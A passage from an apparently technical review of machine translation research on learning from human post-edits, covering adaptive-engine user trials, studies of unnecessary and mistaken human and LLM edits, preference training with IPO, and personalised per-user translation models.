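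The engine gained 6.7 BLEU points when scored against the students' own post-edits, but only 1.8 when scored against the published German patents, which were not edited from the engine's drafts. One reason is that a correct edit need not match the published text. A student translated "image recorder" as *Bildaufnahmeapparat*, and the engine learned the word, but the published patent has *Bildaufnehmer*. Learning the student's word saves the student from making the same edit again, but doesn't bring the translation closer to the patent.

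The students spent an average of 812 milliseconds per character on the first day with the fixed engine. Learning from edits saved about 30 milliseconds, or 3.7%, which was not statistically significant. By the fifth day, practice had saved 236 milliseconds, about eight times as much. Bentivogli and colleagues also found no reliable saving in time. In the patent trial, sentences that needed more editing did take longer, but that doesn't prove that less editing would make the same translator faster, because difficult sentences need both more changes and more thought.

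Domingo and colleagues had three professional translators correct Spanish translations of descriptions of medical equipment. Each translator corrected the same two 150-sentence documents, one with the fixed engine and the other with the adaptive engine. Nobody told them which was which, but all three identified the adaptive engine afterwards. Its edit rate was 5.3 percentage points lower on the first document and 4.2 points lower on the second, though only the second difference was statistically significant.

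On the first document, the average time per sentence fell from 37.9 to 30.4 seconds with the adaptive engine, but only one translator had used that engine there. The saving could have come from that person being faster than the other two. A follow-up, *A User Study of the Incremental Learning in NMT* (Domingo, García-Martínez and colleagues, 2020), added three translators and gave the times for each person. The translator who had averaged 30.4 seconds was equally fast with both engines.

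| Translator | Engine used first | Fixed engine, seconds per sentence | Adaptive engine, seconds per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Fixed | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| 2 | Adaptive | 30.5 | 30.4 |
| 3 | Fixed | 38.0 | 27.0 |
| 4 | Adaptive | 37.5 | 47.4 |
| 5 | Fixed | 80.2 | 46.7 |
| 6 | Adaptive | 53.7 | 49.7 |

The average fell from 46.3 to 39.0 seconds, a saving of 16%. Most of this came from translator 5, without whom the average fell from 39.5 to 37.5 seconds, or by 5%. The order of use also mattered. Everyone who used the adaptive engine second was clearly faster with it. Of the three who used it first, one was unchanged and another, who had one month of professional experience, was much slower.

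The follow-up is more convincing on why the drafts improved. The gains came largely from acronyms, device names and specialist terms. For example, the fixed engine translated "end tidal CO2", the carbon dioxide at the end of a breath, as *CO2 maremoto* ("seaquake CO2"), while the adaptive engine learned the correct term, *CO2 espiratorio final*. Translators complained that the adaptive engine invented words, but Domingo and colleagues counted them and found that the fixed engine did so about as often. Two other translators rated the finished texts and found little difference between the engines, with a slight advantage for the adaptive engine on one document.

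### Interactive translation

An interactive tool changes its suggestion while the translator types, which might save work even if the engine never learns. Green, Wang and colleagues (2014) compared such a tool with post-editing in *Human Effort and Machine Learnability in Computer Aided Translation*. They hired 16 professional translators for French to English and another 16 for English to German, at an ordinary commercial rate. Each person translated some sentences with each method.

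Translators were slower in the interactive mode than when post-editing. French sentences took 54.6 seconds instead of 46.0 (19% longer), and English sentences took 63.3 seconds instead of 51.8 (22% longer). All the translators had used post-editing before, but none had used the interactive tool, and many thought they could have become as fast with practice. Independent raters slightly preferred the interactive translations from French but found no reliable difference for translations into German.

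Green and colleagues kept the engine fixed during the sessions and adjusted it afterwards using the corrections. They trained on the first three sentences of each screen and tested on the last two, to imitate a translator moving through a document. For German, training on interactive corrections reduced the edit rate from 44.05% to 42.35%, while training on ordinary post-edits reduced it from 41.05% to 40.34%. They concluded that interactive corrections are easier to learn from.

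The comparison was slightly uneven because the interactive version also used about 850 extra features from the tool's logs, most of which recorded which source word matched which translated word. Without those features, the edit rate fell only to 43.99%, a smaller improvement than post-edits gave. Green and colleagues note that a separate program could have produced similar word matches for the post-edits. So the interactive version's advantage probably came from the extra features rather than from the corrected texts.

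Daems and Macken (2019), in *Interactive adaptive SMT versus interactive adaptive NMT*, compared users' experiences of statistical and neural versions of interactive, adaptive translation. Both versions were adaptive, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning. Domingo and colleagues found that their three participants had a slightly better opinion of machine translation than Daems and Macken's participants did. They attributed this to their participants' experience with post-editing, which suggests that satisfaction in such trials depends partly on who takes part.

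### A trial with a language model

Wang and colleagues tested CHORUS with 30 licensed English–Chinese translators. Each translated 40 sentences, half with CHORUS and half with GPT-5.3 in an ordinary chat window. GPT-5.3 wrote the first draft in both cases. With CHORUS, translators took 33.8% less time (95% confidence interval about 23% to 43%), and their final translations scored 3.1 BLEU points higher against independent references.

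This is a much larger saving than in the earlier trials, but the two conditions differed in far more than memory. CHORUS has seven assistants that each check one aspect of a translation, such as terminology or style, and an interface built for revision. The chat window had neither, and the researchers cleared its history between sentences, so translators had to restate their preferences each time. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to the workflow as a whole and leave testing its separate parts to future work.

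Some results fit the idea that the tool learned from edits. The time saved grew as participants worked through the sentences, and their translation quality rose with CHORUS but stayed roughly flat with the chat window. But participants had only five minutes to practise, and people also get faster as they learn a new interface. Testing a version of CHORUS with its memory switched off would separate the two explanations.

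### When reference translations stand in for edits

Trials with translators are expensive, so most research on adaptive translation simulates the edits. In *Learning from Post-Editing* (Denkowski, Dyer and Lavie, 2014), the program translates a sentence, receives an existing human translation as if it were the correction, learns from it and goes on to the next sentence. This assumes that the translator would rewrite every draft until it was identical to the existing translation.

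Real translators don't do this. In the forest sentence from Kreutzer and colleagues' study, the reference mentions an island that the English sentence does not, so training on that reference would teach the engine to add the island. A post-editor might change only *dicker*, which would concentrate the gradient step on the actual error.

Denkowski and colleagues compared learning from independent references with learning from post-edits of a similar engine's output, using English–Spanish news sentences that had both. Learning from the references improved their system by 0.6 BLEU points, while learning from the post-edits improved it by 1.3. Logacheva (2014) similarly found that an engine with added post-edits scored 1.5 BLEU points higher than one with added references.

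In 2019, Domingo and colleagues tested learning from edits on the same medical documents in simulation and with real translators. In the simulation, learning lowered the edit rate by 5.5 percentage points on the first document but only 1.1 on the second. With real translators, the reductions were 5.3 and 4.2 points, so the simulation underestimated the benefit on the second document.

Comparing translations with a reference can also be misleading about which is better. Green and colleagues describe the French phrase *une ligne de chimiothérapie antérieure*, which an independent reference translates as "previous chemotherapy treatment". The original engine wrote "previous chemotherapy line". After training on corrections, it wrote "one line of chemotherapy before", which exactly matched two of the translators' versions. BLEU would still have scored the original draft higher. For German overall,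 the same training lowered BLEU scores but reduced the amount of editing.

Simulations can also overstate how well a system learns from edits. A published translation usually has fewer mistakes than a quick edit, and the program standing in for the translator never gets tired or overlooks an error. Simulations also can't measure how long a person takes to edit, so they can't show whether better drafts make translators faster.

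They are more useful for comparing methods. In *Continuous Learning from Human Post-Edits for Neural Machine Translation*, Turchi, Negri and colleagues (2017) compared several ways to update a neural engine on incoming corrections and found significant gains over fixed engines in two language pairs. Simianer and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that BLEU over a whole document can hide whether the engine gets a word right after a single correction, which is what a user cares about most. They proposed measuring this directly on words that the engine has seen in exactly one earlier reference.

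Simulations also suggest that better engines gain less from corrections. Negri and colleagues tested English–Italian engines on a computing project. Learning from each sentence added 5.3 BLEU to a general engine but only 2.9 to one they had already trained on 416,000 sentences from the same project. Denkowski and colleagues likewise saw larger gains on TED talks than on news, which was closer to the engine's training data. The trials before 2020 may therefore overstate how much editing the same method would save with a current model, except where a client uses terms that could not have been in its training data.

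Edits by a language model, like those behind *North Small Translate*, start from a machine's draft, just as a translator's edits do. They therefore avoid the main problem with references. But they can't reflect a particular client's preferences unless someone has given those preferences to the model.

### Short jobs and willing participants

A short trial could miss a later decline in quality. A translator takes about an hour and a half to two hours to work through a document of 150 sentences, and the patent trial lasted five days, with sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. A product might receive corrections for years, and Etchegoyhen and colleagues saw engines lose quality over thousands of simulated updates. Their results also favoured periodic retraining on all the accumulated corrections over single updates alone.

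The trials tested each engine on the kind of text it was learning from. None of them reports how well the engine translated other material afterwards, although a gradient step for a medical term could make the translation of a legal text worse. Chatterjee, Gebremelak and colleagues noted that a system in real use receives texts from many fields in turn, so past corrections may not resemble the next job. Domingo and colleagues also gave each translator a separate copy of the engine, so no translator was affected by another's edits.

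The participants were translation students or professionals who knew they were in a study and had no reason to enter false corrections, but they could still make mistakes. In the cutting-machine patent, the student who changed *Schaufeln* to *Klingen* also submitted *neigbar* ("able to tilt") where the source has "inclined", and the engine learned from both words.

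## Annotation studies: missed errors and over-correction in human edits

An edit rate measures how much a person changed, but not whether the changes were correct or necessary. To find out, someone has to compare the source, the machine's draft and the edited text, and judge every change. Researchers who did this found that most edits are correct, but that editors also miss many errors and change a good deal of text that was already acceptable.

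### What happens to each error

In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026) had two groups correct French machine translations of abstracts from English papers on natural language processing. One group was 16 researchers in that field, whom the organisers encouraged to edit translations of their own abstracts. The other was four people with a background in translation or linguistics. The study calls them translators, although some were students or professors. Both groups had instructions to make the text fit for a French-language journal, and nobody knew which of three commercial engines had produced a draft.

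Both groups had edited the same 24 abstracts. Annotators marked the errors in the draft and each edited version of these abstracts, and sorted the results into five outcomes.

| Outcome | Translators | Subject experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed an error | 194 | 255 |
| Replaced correct text with an equally correct variant | 49 | 99 |
| Changed an error, but the text was still wrong | 33 | 30 |
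| Made correct text wrong | 26 | 33 |
| Left an error untouched | 131 | 68 |

The translators made 302 changes. Of these, 64% fixed an error, 16% replaced correct text with an equally correct variant, and 20% (59 changes) left or created an error. They also left untouched 131 of the 358 errors in the drafts (37%). The experts fixed 72% of the errors and left 19% untouched, but they changed correct text more often, 132 times compared with the translators' 75. When changing correct text, the translators introduced an error in 35% of cases and the experts in 25%.

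Minder and colleagues also gave each text a quality score, starting at 100 and subtracting penalties per 100 words of source text: 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The drafts averaged 61.7, the translators' versions 77.9 and the experts' versions 87.2. COMET, an automatic score computed by a neural network, rose by less than one point for either group across all 337 edited abstracts, so a developer who relied on it would have concluded that the editing barely improved the drafts.

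The edit rate was misleading too. It averaged 8.0% for the translators and over 10 percentage points more for the experts, which made the drafts look better when translators edited them, but the translators had left more errors in place. Minder and colleagues suggest that translators either follow the professional rule of making only necessary changes or lack the knowledge to spot specialist errors. The counts fit both explanations. The translators changed less of the correct text, but their versions also averaged 2.6 terminology errors each, against 1.6 for the experts. A model trained to minimise these translators' edits would not be penalised for a wrong term that they didn't recognise.

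With only four translators, one person can affect the results a lot, and all the critical errors in the edited texts were in one text by one translator. Many of the experts also had an unusual advantage, because they had written the source themselves and knew what it meant.

The effect of these mistakes depends on how a developer uses the edits. Changes that turned wrong text into right text outnumbered the reverse by more than seven to one in both groups, so the edited version is usually the better half of a preference pair. *LocQE* (2026), a study of product translations, found a less favourable ratio for whole segments, with the final human version better than the raw machine text in 61% of comparisons and worse in 14%. The edited version is less reliable as a text to imitate. The translators' versions still contained 190 errors, 131 of which the engine had made, and fine-tuning on those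 texts would train the engine to repeat those 131 errors.

With a better engine, such edits could do more harm than good. If the drafts had a tenth as many errors, translators with the same habits would fix about 19 errors and still make correct text wrong in about 26 places. Translators may well leave more text alone when a draft is better, but the evidence on unnecessary changes suggests they would still make some.

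### Changes that the text did not need

Koponen and Salmi (2017), in *Post-editing quality*, judged separately whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary. Five translation students corrected a Finnish machine translation of a 385-word BBC text about sending material to the broadcaster. They were instructed to use as much of the machine translation as possible, and to change a sentence's structure only if its meaning was wrong or unclear. An edit counted as necessary if the translation would be ungrammatical, incomprehensible or inaccurate without it.

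The students edited 679 words. Their edits were correct and necessary for 377 words (56%), correct but unnecessary for 235 (35%), and wrong for 59 (9%). The edits to the remaining eight words mixed necessary and unnecessary changes. Of the 59 wrong edits, 36 were attempts to improve text that was already fine.

They overlooked 36 words that needed correcting, about 8% of all necessary corrections, far below the 37% that Minder and colleagues' translators missed. The BBC text needed no specialist knowledge, which probably explains part of the difference, but the two studies also counted errors differently. Miss rates in a doctoral thesis by de Almeida (2013), which Koponen and Salmi summarise, fall between the two. Post-editors working in two Romance languages missed 11% to 15% of essential changes and introduced new errors in about 5% of cases. Between 16% and 25% of the cases were matters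 of preference.

In the Finnish texts, 84% of insertions were necessary, but 80% of word order changes were not, because Finnish word order is fairly free. Of the deletions, 70% were unnecessary. Most of them removed subject pronouns, which are optional in Finnish, but a tenth of all deletions removed information that the reader needed.

The student who edited the fewest words, 89, had the highest share of correct and necessary edits, at 64%, but also accounted for more than half of the missed corrections. The student who edited the most words, 169, made the most edits that were both wrong and unnecessary.

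Even a necessary correction can take several forms. The BBC text promised to publish a reader's name "unless you ask us not to", and the engine produced the Finnish for "except if you ask us to be". All five students noticed the error, but they fixed it in different ways. One added the missing verb "publish", one wrote "ask that we not use it", and two replaced "ask" with "forbid". The fifth deleted a word that the grammar required. A system trained on any single student's edit would get at most one of the valid answers, which matters when a developer decides whether a correction should apply to one user or to everyone.

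Whether an edit is necessary depends partly on the job. The draft had two translations of the same English word, and Koponen and Salmi classed edits that made the wording consistent as unnecessary because the task called for light editing. In a technical manual, the same edits would be necessary. The 35% figure therefore reflects two researchers' judgment about one kind of task, and a stricter client would count fewer edits as over-correction.

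### Correcting words and marking them

Each participant in Kreutzer and colleagues' study worked on 300 sentences. They corrected 100, only marked the wrong words in another 100, and could choose either method for the rest. They left 3 of 1,035 sentences unchanged when correcting (0.29%), compared with 273 of 1,042 left without a mark when marking (26.2%). They also changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

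Over-correction does not explain the whole difference. Kreutzer and colleagues had removed every sentence whose draft exactly matched the reference translation, so the remaining drafts were more likely to contain errors. People also can't mark a missing word. But the two sets of drafts were of similar quality by automatic measures, and it is hard to believe that 99.7% of one set needed correcting while a quarter of the other had no wrong words. Someone already editing a sentence can easily improve its style too, as the post-editor did by replacing "es war" in the forest sentence, whereas someone marking errors has no way to do this.

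Editors missed errors too, even in sentences they changed. One TED speaker mentioned a program called "cadnano", which the engine turned into "Caboano", and the wrong name stayed in the corrected text. Another speaker said "I look at the chemistry of the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. The engine's translation made "today" the time when the speaker was looking, and the post-editor changed this to *täglich* ("daily"), which moved the sentence even further from the source. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it is passed along. The engine's mistake reads smoothly, so the editor misses it while fixing more obvious problems.

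Markings avoided some over-correction, but people were less consistent when making them. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Same person, repeated sentences | Different people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correcting | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Marking | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Free choice of method | 0.78 | 0.47 |

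The figures compare only the share of words each person changed or marked in a sentence. Two editors could therefore appear to agree closely while changing different words, so the table may overstate how consistent the corrections were.

Despite the low agreement, the markings contained useful information. Training on either the real markings or the corrections gave 24.6 BLEU, compared with 24.1 for randomly chosen marks. Training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as much human effort as all the markings, also gave 24.1. Markings became the more efficient choice once annotators had spent about five and a half hours in total.

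Three bilingual raters then compared the trained models with the original on about 120 sentences each. When the translations differed, they preferred the model trained on corrections in 49.1% of cases and the original in 34.7%. For the model trained on markings, the figures were 43.0% and 36.4%. Both kinds of training helped on balance but made about a third of the altered translations worse.

Marking is a practical remedy when the only purpose is to collect training data. When participants could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 61.9% of the sentences, although most said they generally preferred correcting. A translator with a client has to produce a finished text, so marking would add work to the edit.

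### Automatic post-editors that rewrite good text

An automatic post-editor is a program that takes a source text and a draft translation and returns a corrected version. Developers often train such programs on human post-edits, and the share of drafts that editors left unchanged varies widely between datasets. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) used a German set in which only 6.4% of 7,000 drafts were unchanged and a Russian set in which 56.7% of 9,290 were. A program trained on the German set would have few examples of leaving a draft alone.

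Large language models can edit translations without training on post-edits, and they too tend to rewrite. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) used human translations from English into 54 languages, along with human post-edits of them. They gave the same drafts to six open-weight models, none larger than about 32 billion parameters, and told them to edit "if necessary". The models changed 87% to 99% of the drafts, depending on the model and the type of text, while the human post-editors changed 52.2%. The human figure covers only drafts that passed a quality filter, and the average over all 54 languages without the filter was 42.8%.

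The models and the human post-editors also tended to revise different drafts. The people were slightly more likely to revise literal translations and the models were more likely to revise free, idiomatic ones, but the correlations were weak (0.03 for the people and between −0.07 and −0.11 for the models).

Frequent rewriting doesn't always lower quality. On MetricX, an automatic estimate of translation error where lower is better, the human drafts scored 3.02. The best model's edits improved this to 2.76, but the worst model's edits raised it to 5.73. Marmonier and colleagues computed these scores against the human post-edits, so the scores favour edits that resemble those. The best model's result suggests that many of its extra changes were harmless, like the correct but unnecessary edits in Finnish. They would still be a problem for a developer using them as corrections, because most wouldn't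 show what was wrong with the draft.

A more capable model behaved in much the same way. In *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to post-edit 3,277 documents selected from the output of several translation systems. With two ordinary prompts, it changed 99.5% and 99.9% of the documents. A document counted as changed after a single edit, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the figures for segments. But the changes were large, with a median similarity between draft and edited version below 0.6, where 1 means no change. The edited versions also preserved slightly less of the original content than the drafts had.

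An automatic post-editor that edits more often doesn't necessarily fix more errors. *Confident but Wrong* (2026) compares two post-editors for English–Sinhala translation. One left the draft unchanged in 71.5% of cases and had a success rate of 4.0%. The other left it unchanged in only 48.0% of cases, but its success rate was 2.5%. When the second post-editor addressed fluency problems, most of its edits changed punctuation.

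### Instructions, examples and filters

The simplest remedy is to ask annotators to make fewer changes. Snover and colleagues coached their annotators to do this when they introduced the edit rate, and Koponen and Salmi gave their students similar instructions, but the students still made many unnecessary edits. Neither the Finnish nor the German study compared people with and without such coaching, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

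Kanojia and colleagues tested this directly in a language model. In a stricter prompt, they told GPT-5.5 to make minimal edits, named the target language and warned that the automatic quality scores it received could be wrong. The model still rewrote more than 98% of the documents. Its edits preserved content better, scoring 0.911 on their measure, compared with 0.863 for the drafts and 0.839 for the better of the earlier prompts. The prompt changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due to the instruction to make minimal edits.

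Past corrections can show a model what a client wants and make it less likely to impose its own style. *LangMark* (2025) presents 206,983 post-edits of marketing texts in seven languages by professional linguists. Without examples, even strong language models struggled to improve on the client's specialised translation engine. With the 20 most similar past translations in the prompt, GPT-4o improved the engine's output in every language except Portuguese.

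Another approach is to find the errors first and correct only those. In *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026), one language model checks the draft for errors before another edits it. For English–German translations, this raised the COMET score by 3.46 points with Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 2.99 points for a single editing step with Claude Opus 4.5. Checkers vary widely in strictness. When seven models checked the same 4,031 edited translations for remaining errors, one flagged 31.8% of them and two flagged only 5.1%. A strict checker sends many more texts back for editing, including some that may need no further change.

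In Kanojia and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse when it received error flags from xCOMET, a program that marks suspected errors. It rewrote a few more documents and lost a little more content. On earlier translations that people had also annotated, xCOMET flagged 6.77 passages per paragraph, while a human annotator flagged 0.72. A model that receives about nine times as many flags as a human would give will probably change a lot of correct text.

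Kanojia and colleagues therefore limited which edits they used. They considered an edited version only if the selected translation was in the wrong language or had a MetricX score among the worst 5% for its language pair. In the second case, they used the edit only if it scored at least as well as the unedited translation. They replaced 29 of 3,277 documents. This kept nearly all the unnecessary rewriting out of the final set, but it depends on MetricX, which agreed with human preferences between two translations only 58% of the time.

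*Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) instead filters after editing. Its grammar-correction method first makes a language model over-correct on purpose, to catch as many errors as possible, and then removes the unnecessary edits in a separate step. A careful prompt is not enough for that step, since overall performance fell when three GPT models did the filtering with explicit instructions to avoid unnecessary changes.

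Developers could filter human edits in a similar way. For English–Finnish, they could ignore edits that change only word order, since 80% of them were unnecessary. But they would also lose the 20% that were necessary, and a rule based on Finnish would fail in a language where word order determines meaning. None of these studies trained a translation engine on human edits filtered by type.

### Training on the draft and the edit together

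Developers who fine-tune on post-edits usually discard the drafts, which can be a mistake. When Berger and colleagues trained a language model to imitate German post-edits, the faulty drafts also became more probable, although they were not in the training data. For Russian, the probability of the drafts rose even more than that of the post-edits. A draft and its post-edit usually share most of their words, so making one more probable tends to make the other more probable too.

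Berger and colleagues therefore trained on preference pairs. They used a relative of DPO called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which minimises

( log [π(ȳ | x) / π_ref(ȳ | x)] − log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] − 1/(2β) )²

Here y is the draft, ȳ the post-edit, π the model in training and π_ref the starting model. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the log-probabilities of ȳ and y widens relative to the starting model. IPO's loss is lowest at a fixed gap of 1/(2β). With the β of 0.1 used here, that gap is 5, so the odds of the post-edit against the draft should become e⁵, or about 148, times what they were in the starting model. A fixed target suits post-edits because the post-edit is always the preferred text and training repeats the same pairs many times.

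They compared this with imitation and with a two-stage method that first imitates the post-edits and then trains on imitation and IPO together. In the table of test results, the first two columns show how often the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft, and the last two show xCOMET quality scores, where higher is better.

| Training | German, post-edit more probable | Russian, post-edit more probable | German quality | Russian quality |
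| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 59.5% | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Imitation | 61.7% | 57.2% | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 68.3% | 62.3% | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| Imitation, then both | 69.3% | 68.4% | 95.91 | 95.85 |

Imitation brought the translations up to the quality of the human post-edits, which scored 95.55 for German and 95.29 for Russian. Adding preference pairs improved the translations slightly more. IPO alone did poorly for Russian because the starting model often translated its instructions instead of the source text, and preference training wasn't enough to teach it the task.

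The gains over imitation are statistically significant but small. Berger and colleagues used xCOMET both to decide when to stop training and to measure the results, and Kanojia and colleagues later found that xCOMET was only weakly related to human ratings among very good translations. An earlier version of MetricX, which was not used in training, also scored the combined method higher than imitation in both languages, so the improvement is probably real, although no human raters compared the translations.

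A missed error such as "Caboano" appears in both the draft and the post-edit, so it largely cancels out of the IPO formula. The combined method would still learn the error to some extent because it includes imitation.

Over-correction is harder to remove this way. In the forest sentence, the pair trains the model to prefer *dichten* to *dicker*, but also to prefer "es handelte sich um" to "es war", which was already fine. Berger and colleagues note that when two texts share a long opening, the whole gap has to come from the words that differ. The model can therefore reach much of the target by avoiding "es war".

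## Disagreement between translators, and whether to learn per user or for everyone

Another translator might have left "es war" alone in the forest sentence, and a system that learned from both would receive conflicting corrections. Such conflicts are common. In *Design and Analysis of a Large Corpus of Post-Edited Translations*, Wisniewski, Singh and colleagues (2013) had two translators independently correct the same 1,000 machine translations in each direction between French and English. Both had instructions to stay as close to the draft as possible, yet only 12% of their post-edits were identical. The edit rate between the two versions was 25.8%, compared with 29.1% between a statistical engine's French drafts and their post-edits elsewhere in the corpus. The figures come from different sentences, but they suggest that two corrected versions can differ almost as much as a draft and its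 correction.

### How much professionals differ

Averages can hide these differences. Scarton, Forcada and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating post-editing effort*, had five professionals correct the same 1,047 Spanish machine translations. Their average edit rates ranged only from 25% to 32%, but the fastest translator took 2.4 seconds per word and the slowest 4.2. Each translator's times correlated at about 0.6 with the average of the other four, so the translators only partly agreed on which segments were hard.

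Vela, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow*, gave three professional translators the same 100 English news sentences. For each sentence, they could edit a machine translation, edit a match from the translation memory or start from scratch. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), was 0.26 to 0.49 for the number of edits but only 0.05 to 0.20 for the choice of starting text. All three chose the machine translation for most sentences, but not always the same ones. The published counts imply that two translators made the same choice about 68% of the time, compared with 65% expected by chance. Kappa for editing time was slightly below zero, but this is less informative because kappa counts 41 and 42 seconds as a disagreement unless the times are grouped into bands.

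Some larger collections can't be used to isolate disagreement between translators. In *DivEMT* (Sarti, Bisazza and colleagues, 2022), 18 professionals worked on the same English documents in six target languages. They left about 25% of Google Translate's sentences unedited in Dutch and Italian, but only about 3% in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. Only one person edited each machine translation, so there are no two corrections of the same draft to compare. The abstracts that Minder and colleagues collected have up to three post-edits each, but each post-edit starts from a different engine's draft.

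The clearest recent evidence comes from *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025). In the main task, 12 professionals corrected Italian translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, and 12 others corrected Dutch translations of the same texts. In each language, three people saw the plain draft and nine saw it with possible errors highlighted. For three of the nine, the highlights marked text that at least two of three earlier translators had edited. The other six saw highlights from one of two automatic methods.

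The Italian translators changed 5% of the characters without highlights and 12% to 16% with them. The Dutch translators changed 14% without highlights and 9% to 11% with them. The drafts had similar numbers of errors in both languages, so Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may partly explain the difference. But the six people who worked without highlights also differed greatly as individuals in the share of characters they changed.

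| Texts | Fast translator | Average-speed translator | Slow translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, biomedical | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Italian, social media | 7% | 14% | 5% |
| Dutch, biomedical | 2% | 19% | 10% |
| Dutch, social media | 7% | 32% | 18% |

Excluding the heaviest Dutch editor leaves two who average about 9%, and the apparent effect of highlights on Dutch disappears. The Italian effect is harder to explain this way, because even the heaviest Italian editor without highlights changed less than the average Italian editor with highlights.

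More editing did not reliably produce better translations. In a sample that reviewers annotated, the Italian texts edited without highlights had 98 errors on average. Those edited with the two kinds of automatic highlights had 99 and 119, and only the highlights based on human agreement lowered the average, to 44. A developer who adds automatic highlights to an editing tool could therefore collect many more corrections without getting better ones.

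### Mistakes, taste and clients' rules

Two translators can disagree because one of them is wrong. Sarti and colleagues planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, including one in a medical abstract where "no significant differences" became "significant differences". Only 10 of the 24 translators corrected it.

Taking the majority resolves mistakes only when most people get the passage right. If each translator independently has an 80% chance of getting it right, a majority of three is right 90% of the time. If the chance is 10 in 24, as for the missing negation, the majority is right only 38% of the time, which is worse than one translator alone. But at least one of the three corrects the error 80% of the time, so a correction that only one person makes may be worth checking before it is discarded.

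Other disagreements are matters of taste. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization*, compared novels that two professionals had each translated into English. One translated an Italian sentence as "The sea plays funny tricks" and the other as "The sea makes extraordinary changes." Programs trained to identify whether a translation came from the first translator, the second or a machine were right 86% of the time on average, so much of the variation is systematic. Kreutzer and colleagues' participants were also more consistent with themselves than with each other.

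Averaging translators' edits can't resolve a difference in taste, because neither version is more correct. It only favours the more common taste, or the translator who edits most. A publisher can impose a style guide for one book or series, but two translators with no common client have no reason to accept the same one, so the system has to keep their preferences separate or choose between them arbitrarily.

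Translators may also be following different clients' rules. One company might require the formal form of address and another the informal one. Each company can settle the matter for itself with a style guide or a termbase (a list of approved translations for terms), but no single rule is right for both. Even a personal model has the wrong scope here, because a translator who works for both companies needs two sets of preferences.

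The reason for an edit is hard to infer from the edit alone. In *Confident but Wrong*, the language model GPT-5.2 sorted human edits into categories, with a separate one for preferences about word order, register or word choice in text that was already correct. Such sorting can help separate taste from error, but it can't identify a client's rule that appears nowhere in the text. A developer therefore also needs to record which client each edit was for.

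### Two translators and one term

A "virtual ward" is a British health service that gives patients hospital care at home. *APEX-VW* (Escribe, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a document that mentions virtual wards 35 times. The translation engine consistently wrote *sala virtual* ("virtual room"), and the linguist had to keep replacing it with *unidad de hospitalización virtual* ("virtual hospitalisation unit"). In another document, a different engine used several translations, including *servicio de hospitalización virtual* ("virtual hospitalisation service").

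Suppose that Ana always changes *sala* to the *unidad* version, and Bruno always changes it to the *servicio* version. Ana makes 300 corrections and Bruno makes 100. If the contexts are alike, a pooled model that imitates them chooses the probability p of Ana's term that maximises

300 log p + 100 log(1 − p)

The maximum is at p = 300/400, or 75%. An engine that always outputs the most probable term will write Ana's, and Bruno will have to change it every time. A third user, Carla, will also see Ana's term, even if her client uses Bruno's. If the engine instead picks terms at random according to their probabilities, Carla may see both in one document.

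Learning from preference pairs causes a different problem if the engine keeps updating. Once it writes Ana's term, she has nothing to correct and produces no more pairs. Bruno keeps correcting the term, which pushes the engine towards his until it switches. Then Ana starts correcting again. Star ratings are too unreliable to decide between the two terms.

With two personal models, Ana and Bruno each get the term they prefer and can stop making the correction. But Carla gets the original shared engine, which still writes *sala virtual*. Because the models are fully separate, she doesn't benefit from the one thing Ana and Bruno agree on, that *sala virtual* is a poor translation.

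A combined system could learn from everyone to avoid *sala virtual*, and learn the replacement separately for each user. One simple way is to estimate the probability that Carla wants Ana's term as

(m × pooled share + times Carla chose Ana's term) / (m + times Carla chose either term)

where m sets how much weight the pooled share gets. With m = 2 and a pooled share of 75%, Carla starts with Ana's term. If she changes it to Bruno's once, the estimate falls to 50%, and after a second change it is 37.5%, so the engine switches to Bruno's term for her.

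If all three work for the same health service, a termbase is simpler. In Escribe and colleagues' project, a third linguist checked the finished translations and made the terms consistent. The project's termbase grew from 21 entries to 215. As with a translation memory, a new entry takes effect at once and is easy to remove.

### How personal models work

A personal model doesn't need to be a complete copy of the engine. Wuebker, Simianer and DeNero (2018), in *Compact Personalized Models for Neural Machine Translation*, stored only each user's differences from a shared model:

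user's weights = shared weights + user's offset

Their production system at Lilt could handle about 10 million weights per user, but the shared engine had 36.2 million. They therefore penalised the offsets during training by adding

λ × sum over all blocks of √(number of weights in the block) × (length of the block's offset)

to the loss, where a block is one table of weights in the network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty depends on the offset's length, not its square, so its pull towards zero does not weaken as the offset shrinks. Blocks that contribute little end up with offsets near zero, and the system doesn't have to store them. The compact English–German model for a user with financial texts needed 6.7 million weights, or about 27 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

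Training a compact model on 48,000 of this user's earlier segments raised BLEU from 35.7 to 47.6, the same gain as storing the full set of differences. Across six other language directions, with 8,000 to 10,000 segments each, compact models gained an average of 14.3 BLEU and full models 15.5. Both averages include the effect of learning from each test sentence's reference translation after translating the sentence.

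Michel and Neubig (2018), in *Extreme Adaptation for Personalized Neural Machine Translation*, used far less data and storage. They adapted the engine to the speaker of a TED talk, not to the translator, with about 94 sentences per talk. Each speaker had one number for every word in a vocabulary of 40,000, which the engine added to that word's score:

word's new score = usual score + speaker's number for the word

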